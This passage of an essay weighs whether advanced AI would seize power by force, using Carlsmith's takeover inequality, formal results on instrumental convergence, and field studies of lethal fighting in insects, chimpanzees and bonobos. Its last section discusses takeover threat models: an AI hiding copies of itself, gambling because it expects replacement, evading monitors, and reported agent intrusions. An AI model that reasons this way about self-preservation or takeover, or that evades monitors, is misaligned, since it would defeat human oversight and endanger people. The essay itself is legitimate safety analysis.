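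Putting the Hawk-Dove values into the inequality gives V/2 − C/2 > 0, which holds when V exceeds C, the condition under which a population ends up all hawks. The two models differ in other ways. The inequality describes one agent's decision and accounts for everyone else's behaviour only through p, whereas the Hawk-Dove game predicts how common hawks will become. In the game, an animal that retreats from a hawk gets nothing, but an AI might value its best benign alternative highly. The simple game also has no term for inhibitions, although a dog bred for docility has something like them.

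The inequality also shows how Carlsmith understands the classic argument for AI risk. He thinks writers such as Bostrom assume an AI so capable that it could take over very easily, by many different methods, and almost certainly succeed. If p is close to 1, the value of failure hardly matters. If there are many methods, the AI can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out, so I is close to 0. The inequality then reduces to S > B, which means the AI attempts a takeover if it would gain anything at all. The argument can therefore reach strong conclusions from very weak assumptions about the AI's goals.

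Carlsmith uses Bostrom's example of an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has made a single paperclip. If the AI is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, and people would destroy the paperclip if the takeover failed, then B is 0.999, S is 1 and F is 0. The chance of success has to exceed 99.9%, so a 1% risk of failure is enough to deter the AI. If an AI instead wants as many paperclips as possible, and people would let it make only a hundredth of what it could make after a takeover, then B is 0.01 and any chance of success above 1% is enough.

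Whether an agent wants to take over depends on the kind of takeover available. Carlsmith notes that someone might like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but have no use for one they first had to destroy with nuclear weapons. An agent with several goals may also have to sacrifice some of them to take over. A person who wants a paperclip and a week with their family would do better to stay at home than to spend a month conquering the world to check on the paperclip. A defender of the classic argument can answer that a powerful enough AI could achieve all its goals at once, but that assumes even more capability.

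Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's post, objects that a takeover can be easy without being rational. Even with p at 1, success minus inhibitions must be worth more than the best benign alternative. He expects the gain from takeover to shrink in some cases as takeover becomes easier. He also thinks the usual argument proves too much, because if living among powerful agents with different values were reason enough to attack them, history would contain far more attempts at world takeover than it does. This counts against the claim that such agents will seek power by force whatever the consequences, but not against the inequality, because most people and most states have had a very low p.

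The reply that convergence only ever predicted power-seeking where it benefits the agent is true, but it gives somewhat too much credit to the people who relied on convergence. Carlsmith observes that arguments for AI risk tend to move quickly from an AI having goals to its trying to take over, without examining the trade-offs that a less than all-powerful system would face. He says his own earlier report on power-seeking did this to some extent, although he points out that it did discuss benefits and drawbacks. The theory always allowed for the drawbacks of seeking power, but they were easy to ignore when the AI was assumed to be able to take over with almost no effort or risk.

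### What the theorems prove

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to prove how far power is a convergent goal. Tarsney imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes. We know nothing else about its goals, so every outcome is equally likely to be the one it likes best. He measures the agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. He then defines three strengths of convergence for an agent choosing between two positions, one more powerful than the other. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it is practically certain to.

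The answer depends on what "more powerful" means. Suppose one position lets the agent choose between tea and coffee, and another lets it choose between tea, coffee and juice. Each drink is equally likely to be its favourite, and there are no ties. If the agent likes juice best, which has probability 1/3, it must take the second position. Otherwise both positions offer its favourite, and it picks between them at random. It therefore chooses the second position with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Power in this sense, where one position offers everything the other does and more, is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

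Tarsney gets absolute convergence if the stronger position improves on the weaker one in every direction, so that the agent can get more of whatever it wants. Money, energy and computing power come close to this. He also considers a looser comparison, in which a position is more powerful if it offers a larger range of lotteries once the weaker position's outcomes are relabelled. This yields only weak convergence, because the extra lotteries may not affect which position the agent chooses. It yields strict convergence if the larger range also surrounds the relabelled smaller one on every side.

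Many pairs of positions do not fit any of these comparisons. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict which position an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His example has ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the rest at 1/12.

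An agent that is easy to please, with nine outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, prefers to rule out the bad one, because it then gets 1 for certain instead of an average of 11/12 in the other position. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and nine worth 0, prefers to raise the chance of the good one, which gives it an average of 3/12 instead of 1/9. Both agents want power, but we can't predict what either will do from that alone unless we know which kind of agent it is.

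Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is the exception because it provides both. Nobody is likely ever to have it, but Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. He therefore expects convergence to be most informative about AIs with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, provided that their prospects without seeking power are not already very good and the drawbacks of seeking it are not very great. He thinks convergence may be relatively uninformative about what agents will do in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can hope for so much.

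These provisos match Carlsmith's factors. If absolute power is worth 1, failure is the worst outcome at 0, and the agent has no inhibitions, the inequality becomes p > B, where p is the chance of success and B is the value the agent expects without a takeover. An easily pleased agent that expects 0.95 without a takeover needs more than a 95% chance of success, while a hard-to-please agent that expects 0.1 needs only a little over 10%. Both have a use for absolute power, but ordinary odds would restrain only the easily pleased one.

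Gallow reaches a less favourable result for convergence. He supposes that a superintelligence called Sia has desires drawn at random, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. In a single choice between two options, such as taking over the world or carrying on calculating pi, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An uncertain option mixes good and bad outcomes, so it is seldom the best available, whereas an option with one certain outcome can be very good or very bad. In his three-option example, her chances of choosing each option are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

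He also finds that she is biased towards keeping her present desires and towards options that leave her more choices later. He finds no bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list, and suspects that making herself cleverer would leave more to chance because she couldn't foresee what she would then decide. Some philosophers accept even less of the instrumental convergence thesis. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, and Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that arguments for the thesis first need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

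Gallow and Tarsney differ partly because they describe outcomes differently. In Tarsney's model, two routes can lead to the same outcome, which fits an agent that cares only about the digits of pi. Gallow treats calculating pi after a takeover and calculating it without one as different outcomes, so Sia can care about the route as well as the digits, which is what Carlsmith means by an inhibition. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that anyone who objects should target his way of spreading probability over desires, and that he had no idea which of the biases he describes would prevail in a particular decision.

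Some people have told Gallow that acquiring resources would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for us. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. His answer seems too quick. If a machine that wants to calculate digits of pi becomes more capable and can build a data centre in a week instead of a year, it loses less calculating time and so gives up fewer digits. Greater ability can reduce the downsides of seeking power for agents with many different goals, although it won't remove a direct dislike of seeking it.

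Thorstad concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They take the values that an agent gives to different states of the world, rearrange those values in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting goals favour each option. An agent that has been shut down can't reach any other state, so most of these goals favour staying on. They conjectured from this that agents that plan far ahead would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them.

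In his most original objection, designers add a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If that prediction is correct, people have an easy way to make AI harmless. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much alike, counting options is a poor guide to behaviour and the result about shutdown loses its support. The objection works well against counting options, but it has less force against Tarsney's result about near-absolute power, since an agent with that much power could count sheep and do nearly anything else as well.

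Carlsmith credits Ben Garfinkel with pointing out a limitation of all this work on random goals. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to expect a particular car not to work, since somebody arranged its parts on purpose. Developers also choose and train their systems on purpose, so what is true of most random goals may not be true of the goals those systems end up with. Carlsmith regards it as an open question whether developers can shape an AI's motives well enough.

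Thorstad argues that a catastrophe would need an AI with very bad values. The AI could give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people (a low I), or value some other goal so much that the gain outweighs the harm (a high S). He doubts that developers would build systems with such bad values, partly because language models understand morality well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the objection, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do when pursuing its own goal.

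### What the thesis forbids

If instrumental convergence predicts power-seeking only when power benefits the agent, a critic may say that it predicts nothing. Any behavior would fit, because we could conclude that power benefits the agents that seek it and doesn't benefit those that don't. Gallow makes a related complaint about definitions. If power means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, it is obviously useful, but so are birthday candles that can be had without giving anything up, and nobody expects superintelligent robots to carry those around.

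Tarsney accepts that his simplest results are elementary but denies that they are empty. They imply that an agent will give something up or take some risk to become more powerful. Suppose its current position has an expected value of 0.6, a stronger position has an expected value of 0.8, and trying to reach the stronger one carries a risk of an outcome worth 0. The agent should accept any risk below 25%, since 0.75 × 0.8 is 0.6. Few goals would lead an agent to risk much for a birthday candle, but many would lead it to do so for money or computing power.

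The thesis would therefore be false if capable agents with many different goals and no relevant inhibitions kept turning down useful resources that they could take without loss or risk. It also rules out restraint that doesn't depend on the expected payoff. An agent with S at 1, F at 0, B at 0.6 and no inhibitions should hold back when its chance of success is 0.5 and make the attempt when it is 0.7. If agents seek power only when they have an urge to dominate, as LeCun's argument suggests, an agent without that urge would hold back in both cases. An experimenter could tell the two accounts apart by changing only the odds.

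Whenever an agent passes up an opportunity, a defender of the thesis can say it had an unknown inhibition, and whenever it takes a bad gamble, that it was more ambitious than it seemed. To rule this out, researchers must establish the agent's values independently of the behaviour those values are supposed to explain. Biologists can sometimes do this, as they did when they controlled which of the caged butterflies had recently met females. Someone testing an AI would likewise need to set the stakes, or estimate its inhibitions from other situations, before seeing what it did.

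The thesis also predicts that agents with very different final goals will respond in the same direction when they can gain power with little effort or risk. It would fail if, for example, systems built to make money took such opportunities while systems built to prove theorems or fetch coffee almost never did. Animals are a poor test of this because, although they differ enormously in what they eat and how they live, natural selection has shaped all of them for reproductive success. Their fights can show whether aggression depends on what an animal stands to gain or lose, but not whether agents shaped for entirely different ends would behave the same way.

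## When animals kill, and which reading the record supports

If aggression depends on what an animal stands to gain or lose, animals should kill when the likely gain sufficiently outweighs the risk. Killings test this better than restraint does, because animals that never fight to the death might be avoiding the risk or might simply have no inclination to fight. The most informative cases are insects that get only one chance to breed and chimpanzees that raid their neighbours.

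### Nothing to go back to

In the Hawk-Dove game, every animal ends up playing hawk when the value of the prize, V, exceeds the loss from injury, C. The biologists Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar applied this to fatal fights. An animal that dies loses all the offspring it would have had later, so the loss is the value of its future, Vo. Vo is large for a young stag and zero for an animal that will never get another chance to breed.

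Rivals are sometimes relatives, and an animal that kills its brother destroys copies of many of its own genes. Biologists measure this with relatedness, r, which is 0 for strangers, 0.5 for full brothers in most animals, and 0.75 for full sisters among ants, bees and wasps. Cronin and Monnin (2010), in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, give the condition under which fatal fighting can arise:

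Vo/V < 1 − r

The Hawk-Dove payoffs are enough to derive it. Suppose that nearly everyone is a hawk and that every fight between two hawks kills one of them. A hawk has an even chance of ending up with both the prize and its future, so it averages (V + Vo)/2. A dove that retreats from a hawk keeps its future, Vo. If the rival is a relative, there is also a chance r that it has inherited the same tendency to be a dove, in which case the two share the prize and each gains a further V/2. A rare dove therefore averages Vo + rV/2. Hawks do better if

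(V + Vo)/2 > Vo + rV/2

which simplifies to the condition above. For strangers it says only that the prize must be worth more than the future, which is the old condition V > C with the future as the cost.

Suppose a male would father 8 offspring by winning and could expect 6 more later in life if he withdrew. The ratio of later offspring to those he would gain by winning is 6/8, or 0.75. Against strangers the limit is 1, so fighting to the death can evolve, because a fighter averages 7 offspring and one who withdraws gets 6. Against brothers the limit is 0.5, so a population of all-out fighters would not last. If the male were near the end of his life and could expect only 2 more offspring, the ratio would be 0.25 and he should fight even his brother. If he could expect 40 more, he should usually withdraw from anyone.

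Honeybee queens are the extreme case. A colony has thousands of workers and one queen, who may live for years. When several young queens emerge together, at most one can inherit the colony, and the others have little or no chance of breeding elsewhere. If Vo is 0, the ratio is 0 and the condition holds for any relatives who are not genetically identical. Leimar and McNamara report that newly emerged queens do fight to the death, although they are probably related.

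One species that behaves as predicted could be a coincidence. Fig wasps are better evidence because the number of available females varies between species. Males fight dangerously over the females in their fig, and injuries are more severe in species where fewer females emerge per fig, which makes competition fiercer. Male bowl and doily spiders also fight, sometimes fatally, over webs that contain females, and such webs are hard to find. A model of such contests, fitted to data on these spiders, could account for whether a contest ended in a lethal injury or in one male giving up.

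Weapons follow the same pattern. In many species, short, dangerous horns or tusks evolved into larger ones used mostly for display and pushing. Leimar and McNamara observe that this did not happen where contests are dangerous. For example, a honeybee queen's sting and a male fig wasp's jaws have become efficient at wounding and killing.

They conclude that whether an animal fights dangerously depends more on its prospects outside the contest than on the threat of retaliation. This revises the 1973 argument, which explained restraint mainly by retaliation. A threat deters only an animal with something to lose, so one that would stop a stag won't stop a queen who will die anyway, and it might do little to deter an AI with no future to protect.

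### Queens that give way

When the queen of a colony of the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis* dies, the workers raise a few replacements, which are full sisters. Only one survives. The later-born queen gives way to her elder sister, and the workers eventually kill her. Yet the sisters should fight, as honeybee queens do. A late-born queen has almost no other way to breed, so with Vo at 0 and r at 0.75, the ratio is 0, below the limit of 0.25. In experiments with two queens, the later one did not fight even when researchers had removed one of her elder sister's jaws so that the sister could not bite effectively.

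Cronin and Monnin explain this by adding a possibility that the usual models leave out: both queens may die. The winner may be mortally wounded, and a colony that has run out of young brood cannot raise another queen. If the colony is worth 1, a queen who gives way gets 0.75, because her sister's offspring carry many of her genes. A queen who fights an equal gets 1 if she wins and 0.75 if she loses, an average of 0.875, but only if one of them survives. If d is the chance that both die, fighting is worth 0.875(1 − d), which is less than 0.75 once d exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. Above that risk, a queen does better to give way, even though she will certainly die. Fights do break out among unrelated ant queens that start a nest together, who have no such genetic reason to spare each other.

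Cronin and Monnin wrote the model to explain this ant, so its success there is not an independent test. The model also does not easily explain the result with the damaged jaw. It predicts that a queen who was sure to beat her crippled sister should fight unless the chance of both dying was above 25%, and such a one-sided fight would presumably be less risky than that. Cronin and Monnin suggest that sisters in this species usually differ so little in strength that queens never evolved the ability to judge each other. They also allow that the workers, or the elder queen, may be manipulating the younger one. If their first suggestion is right, the younger queen follows a fixed rule that suits sisters of similar strength, and she keeps following it when one of them is injured.

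### Killing at low risk

A male chimpanzee can live for decades and breed many times, so he has a long future to lose. By the reasoning that applies to honeybee queens, he should rarely risk a fatal fight. Chimpanzees nevertheless kill each other, apparently because the attackers run so little risk. V > C can hold because the prize is very large or because the risk to the attacker is close to zero, and chimpanzees are an example of the second case.

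Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, compiled records from 18 chimpanzee communities that researchers had watched for a combined 426 years. They counted 152 killings in 15 of the communities. Observers saw 58 of these, inferred 41 from evidence such as wounds, and only suspected the other 53. Males made up 92% of the attackers. In the 30 killings between communities where the researchers knew the numbers on both sides, attackers outnumbered defenders by a median of 8 to 1 (range 1 to 32). A typical attacking party had nine males and the victims' party had none, since the victims were often mothers with infants.

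The 8 to 1 figure does not by itself show that chimpanzees avoid bad odds. Chimpanzees that attacked every stranger they met, whatever the odds, would also succeed mostly against lone ones, because a lone victim has no one to help it. To rule this out, we would need to know the numbers in encounters that ended without a death. The victims' identities are more informative. A chimpanzee that killed whoever was in reach would kill mostly members of its own community, because it spends its days among them and seldom meets outsiders. At one site, Kanyawara, researchers recorded meetings with outsiders on 1.9% of the days they followed the animals. Yet outsiders were the victims in 62 of the 99 observed or inferred killings. Attackers also sometimes pulled an infant from its mother and left her alive, although they seemed able to kill her too.

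Some anthropologists argue that people are responsible for the killings, because they feed chimpanzees, cut down forest or bring in disease. Wilson and colleagues compared 16 statistical models of why some communities kill more than others. The best one used only the number of adult males and the population density, and the data supported it 6.8 times more strongly than a model built from three measures of human impact. The highest rate was at Ngogo in Uganda, where nobody had ever fed the chimpanzees, and there were no killings at Bossou, the site that people had altered most. The evidence that both demographic factors matter is weaker, because only density was clearly associated with killing when Ngogo, which had unusually many males and killings, was left out, and only the number of males was when suspected cases were included.

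### What the killers gained

Even when chimpanzees can kill at low risk, selection will favour killing only if it also brings some benefit. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for that benefit at Ngogo in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*. Between 1998 and 2008, members of the Ngogo community killed 21 chimpanzees from neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the northeast. In 2009 the community moved into that area, enlarging its territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%.

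Females had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after. The chance of an infant dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. Wood and colleagues estimate that a female who lived to 50 would raise 2.2 offspring to age three under the earlier conditions and 7.4 under the later ones. If the land caused even half of that improvement, the benefit was very large by the standards of natural selection.

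It is hard to know how much the expansion caused, since the study covers one group before and after one event. A 41% death rate among 15 infants before the expansion is about six deaths, and an 8% rate among 37 afterward is about three, so a few deaths more or less would change the result considerably. The researchers estimated that the risk of death before the expansion was 5.7 times the later risk, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 21.5. They ruled out a larger fruit supply as an explanation, because the supply had not increased after 2009. They also found that the extra births did not come from mothers conceiving sooner after losing an infant, or from more females being free to conceive. But disease or some other change could have coincided with the expansion, and the study had no similar group that kept its old borders for comparison.

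The killings may also have protected the infants. Chimpanzees from other groups are a major cause of infant deaths, and Wood and colleagues point out that the neighbours were weaker after losing so many members. The benefit of killing would then come from removing dangerous rivals as well as from extra food.

The figures describe the gain to the community, but selection acts mainly on individuals. All the infants had fathers from the group, so its males benefited overall, but a male who stayed behind from patrols would still have shared in the new land. The low risk to each attacker may keep this from undermining the raids, because a male avoids little danger by staying behind. The males also don't have to foresee the births, which came months or years after the attacks.

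### The smaller group did the killing

The Ngogo community later split, and members of one group killed members of the other. On 24 June 2015, chimpanzees from the western part of the territory met others from the centre. The two parties would normally have mingled, but the western chimpanzees fell silent and ran, and the others chased them. Sandel, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* that the community had become two separate groups by 2018. Over the next seven years, members of one group attacked the other 24 times and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. The toll may be higher, because another 14 adolescent or adult males from the attacked group disappeared without having shown signs of illness, according to Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’*.

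All the killers came from the Western group, the smaller of the two. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* puts it at 83 chimpanzees, against 107 in the Central group. *Turn-taking in grooming interactions of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) in the wild* gives about 84 and 116. The gap is wider among males, who do most of the fighting. Sciency Thoughts' *Lethal conflict during the fission of a Chimpanzee group* (2026) reports 10 Western and 30 Central males over the age of 12 in 2018, while the grooming researchers observed 15 and 27 males aged 13 or more. The counts may differ because the researchers made them at different times and followed different animals, but the Western males were well outnumbered in both.

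The Ngogo split fits poorly with the idea that group size determines who attacks. Kevin Lee, one of the researchers, says in Arizona State University's *Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'* (2026) that larger groups normally outcompete smaller ones and sometimes drive them to extinction. At Ngogo, the smaller group pushed the larger one out of much of the land they used to share.

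Part of the answer is that a whole group never fights at once. Chimpanzees spread out in small parties to feed, so attackers face only the rivals who are nearby. *Chimpanzees in Uganda are in a 'civil war'* (Nicioli, 2026) reports that five Western males attacked the first victim, a young adult male named Errol, in 2018. KTVZ describes the second lethal attack, in which Western chimpanzees rushed in and surprised several Central ones feeding in a large tree. Ten males can outnumber a victim if they stay together and choose when to attack.

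That explains how the Western group could kill, but not why the Central group did so little killing. Its thirty males could have formed a party of five far more easily than the Western group's ten. The researchers think the Western males were more cohesive. Three of them had kept close company for years, and by 2014, well before the violence, a cluster of only future Western males had appeared. Cohesion plausibly changes the odds of a fight, since a male who cannot count on his companions to join in is in more danger than the size of his party suggests. But the researchers settled on this explanation when they already knew which side was winning. It would be more convincing if someone measured cohesion in several pairs of neighbouring groups and used it to predict which group would attack.

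The split has several possible causes. The community had almost 200 members, which is unusually large, and may have been too big for the males to maintain good relations. Five adult males and a female died in 2014, perhaps including some who had connected the two halves. A new male rose to the top of the hierarchy in 2015, and a respiratory epidemic killed 25 chimpanzees in 2017. Competition for food and mates may have added to the strain. In Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026), Michael Wilson, who led the 2014 survey but took no part in the Ngogo study, suggests that the social ties may have changed because of competition over territory or food, the ages of the males, or kinship. Aaron Sandel suspects that food was not scarce, but his team is still investigating.

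The chimpanzees may have killed because their payoffs had changed. While the community held together, a male's companions helped him defend its borders. After the split the same males competed with him for land and mates, so he had more to gain and less to lose by killing them. But the chimpanzees may also have attacked because they no longer treated the others as members of their own group, whether or not they gained by it. The killings alone do not favour either account. It would help to learn whether Western females raise more young on the land their group has taken, as females of the undivided community did after 2009.

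The only earlier split of this kind happened in the 1970s at Gombe in Tanzania, where members of one group also killed many of their former companions. Researchers there had been feeding the chimpanzees bananas, so some primatologists doubted that the split was natural. Genetic evidence suggests that a chimpanzee community splits about once every 500 years, so biologists can't expect many more cases to test their explanations on.

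### Bonobos

Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are. Wilson and colleagues included four bonobo communities in their survey, with a combined 92 years of observation, and found one suspected killing and no observed or inferred ones. At the average chimpanzee rate, there would have been about 21 observed or inferred killings. But Ngogo, and eastern chimpanzees generally, raise that average a lot. Western chimpanzees killed so seldom that the difference between them and bonobos was not statistically significant.

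Bonobos only partly deserve their reputation for gentleness. In *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) compared nine zoo groups of chimpanzees with 13 of bonobos and found that the chimpanzees were no more aggressive overall, though the two species differed in how they directed aggression at males and females. Zoo groups never meet strangers as wild groups do, so the study is evidence about quarrels between companions and very little about raids. It does suggest that a general lack of aggression isn't the reason bonobos don't kill.

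In August 2024, two bonobo communities met at a fruiting vine in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*, Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues (2026) describe how four females and a male from one community chased and attacked a mother from the other. Soon afterwards, a young female from the attackers' community was carrying the mother's 52-day-old infant. The young female's brother handled the infant roughly and dropped it, and their mother then carried it with apparent care and moved its head towards her nipples. The infant died the next day. The researchers regard the death as a by-product of the attack, because nobody struck the infant during the attack and its body had no visible fatal injury. They also stress that this is a single event.

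Payoffs could explain much of the difference in killing between chimpanzees and bonobos. Ecological conditions seem to let bonobos and western chimpanzees spend more time in groups, so attackers have fewer chances to catch a rival alone. Bonobo communities meet more often when food is plentiful, and members of different communities groom each other and share food, which a killer would risk losing. Male bonobos also have less to gain from killing infants, because females are sexually receptive for long periods, which makes it hard for a male to know which infants are his. Still, the two species separated a very long time ago, and bonobos may now have a temperament that would keep them from killing even a lone rival. It is hard to tell from field records whether bonobos lack the opportunity to kill or the inclination.

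*Origins of violence*, by Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), covers 100 primate species, including humans. It distinguishes mild aggression, within and between groups, from the killing of adults and of infants, and finds that mild and lethal aggression have evolved largely separately. This is some evidence against a single aggressive drive behind both, because such a drive should make species that squabble more also kill more. But it doesn't show that payoffs caused the differences.

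Animals can respond to payoffs without estimating them well. In the model biologists most often use to study this, each rival estimates the other's strength from repeated, error-prone samples. Critics reply that in many species an animal probably learns only about its own condition, or only about its opponent's. In either case, some animals will fight when they should have left, so a few poor decisions are not evidence that payoffs don't matter.

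### Three hypotheses

The record bears on three explanations of animal aggression:

- **An unconditional drive.** Animals have an urge to attack or dominate rivals that does not depend on what they gain or lose.
- **An evolved conditional drive.** Natural selection gave animals an urge that switches on when fighting tends to pay. An agent that did not evolve would have no such urge and no other reason to behave in this way.
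- **General conditional behaviour.** Any agent that is effective at pursuing its goals will use force when force serves them well enough and hold back when it doesn't. Animals are one example, because selection made them effective at reproducing.

Optimists such as LeCun need the evolved conditional drive to be the right explanation, while those who appeal to instrumental convergence need the general one. Few people hold that animals attack regardless of the consequences, but that view is a useful baseline because the record provides the clearest evidence against it.

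Suppose, for illustration, that a record like this one has a probability of 0.1 if the drive is unconditional and 0.9 under each of the other two hypotheses. The 0.1 is above zero because lone victims are easier to kill, so even an indiscriminate attacker would look somewhat selective. The 0.9 is below one because neither conditional hypothesis easily explains why the ant queen spares her crippled sister or why the Central group did not use its numerical advantage.

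The updated probability of each hypothesis is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the record under that hypothesis, rescaled so that the three results add up to 100%. The table shows this calculation for an optimist and a pessimist who disagree about which conditional hypothesis is more likely.

| Hypothesis | Probability of the record | Optimist, before | Optimist, after | Pessimist, before | Pessimist, after |
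|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional drive | 0.1 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Evolved conditional drive | 0.9 | 40% | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| General conditional behaviour | 0.9 | 10% | 18% | 40% | 72% |

The probability of the unconditional drive falls from 50% to 10% for both of them. The optimist still thinks the evolved drive is four times as likely as the general explanation, and the pessimist still thinks the reverse, but each one's confidence in their favourite hypothesis has risen from 40% to 72%. This may be why both sides cite animals as support. The record does fit each side's view, and each has become more confident by ruling out an explanation that the other side never believed.

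Different numbers would change this only if they differed between the two conditional hypotheses. If the Ngogo split led someone to lower both from 0.9 to 0.6, the probability of the unconditional drive would recover slightly, to about 14%, but the optimist and the pessimist would disagree as much as before.

The ant queens are the part of the record most likely to favour one of the conditional hypotheses. A younger queen who worked out her chances would attack a sister who could hardly bite, whereas one following an inherited rule might not, so this case seems to favour the evolved drive. A defender of the general explanation can answer that it covers only agents that pursue their goals effectively, and that a queen who cannot judge her rival doesn't qualify. But the more a defender stresses that ants and chimpanzees do not calculate, the less their behaviour can support a claim about machines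 that would calculate.

Optimists about AI face a similar difficulty. Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'* quotes James Brooks, who points out that bonobos are aggressive and form distinct groups without fighting lethal wars, so evolution does not make such wars inevitable. He is right that close relatives of chimpanzees can live differently. But optimism about AI also requires that only selection makes agents use force when it pays, and no evolved animal can test that claim because selection shaped them all.

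## What taking power by force would cost an advanced AI

If a machine that never evolved would also use force when the gains outweighed the losses, how often it tried to take over would depend on the losses it faced. These could be very different from a stag's or a chimpanzee's.

In Carlsmith's framework, an AI attempts a takeover if its chance of success is high enough to make the attempt more attractive than its best benign alternative. An AI with no inhibitions that values success at 1, failure at 0 and the best benign alternative at 0.4 would need a chance of success above 40%. The kinds of losses that restrain animals either raise that threshold or make it harder to reach.

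People can change many of the risks and losses an AI would face in taking power by force. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith calls this option control and distinguishes it from motivation control, which changes what the AI wants. He compares motivation control to teaching children that stealing is wrong, and option control to making theft difficult.

### Death

A stag that dies loses every calf he might have fathered later, but an AI is software, so destroying one computer does not end it if a copy is running on another. Suppose an AI has hidden ten copies and people have a 90% chance of finding each. If the searches are independent, the chance that people find all ten is about 35%. With fifty copies, the chance of finding them all is about 0.5%.

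But the searches would probably not be independent, because whatever exposes one copy may expose the rest. If investigators have a 50% chance of finding a trace common to all the copies, the AI has at least a 50% chance of losing them all, however many it makes. It would also first have to copy itself off its developer's computers, and the developer might notice.

For a backup to make failure less bad, the AI also has to care about the surviving copy. Carlsmith points out that copies could be selfish, each wanting power only for itself, like clones of a psychopathic egoist. An AI that only wants the digits of pi calculated should care about a copy as much as about itself, since the copy will calculate the same digits. In biologists' terms, this is like a relatedness of 1. For an AI that wants its own instance to keep running, the figure is closer to 0, and a backup makes failure no less bad.

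Developers can retrain an AI instead of deleting it. The software would survive but pursue a different goal, so an AI that cares about its present goal might regard retraining as no better than deletion.

The most worrying possibility is an AI that has little to lose. Honeybee queens fight to the death because they have no other future, and developers replace their models quickly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after giving up on GPT-6.1 Astra. If an AI expects its developer to withdraw it soon, its best benign alternative might be worth 0.1 instead of 0.4, and a 10% chance of success would then be enough to justify trying to take power. The AI might not mind being replaced if its successor had the same goals, much as a parent survives through its offspring, but it could not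 count on the successor having them.

This only matters if the AI has goals that extend beyond its deployment, but Carlsmith thinks an AI could acquire a long-term goal by accident, for instance if it took "harmlessness" to include minimising harm in the distant future. An AI with such a goal and a short deployment would have the same reason to gamble as the queen.

### Failure

Chimpanzees keep their risk of failure low by attacking lone victims. An AI could also wait for a moment of weakness, and unlike a stag it would not have to show its strength first. But stags inherit their judgement from ancestors that survived many contests, whereas an AI planning the first takeover would have no earlier attempts to learn from. It might hold back when it could have won, or attack when it was bound to lose, and even a failed attack could do great harm.

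People might not notice an AI's attack for days. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were in its systems from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on the 19th, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. An attack that needed less than a week could have been over by then. Two groups that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, later found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

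An AI that gets past a monitor is still far from controlling humanity. If a takeover takes five steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 33% chance of succeeding, which is too low for the AI in the example. Trying a method also tends to reveal it. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. A failed attempt may therefore leave the next AI with fewer ways to succeed.

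### Retaliation

Retaliation lowers an AI's chance of success and can also make failure worse. If failure is worth −0.5, the chance of success needed to justify an attempt rises from 40% to 60%.

Other AIs, as well as people, might resist an AI that tried to take power by force. In his comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett argues that the aggressor would face resistance from every AI whose goals its victory would hinder, whether or not those AIs cared about people. He expects that any war of world conquest would have both humans and AIs on each side.

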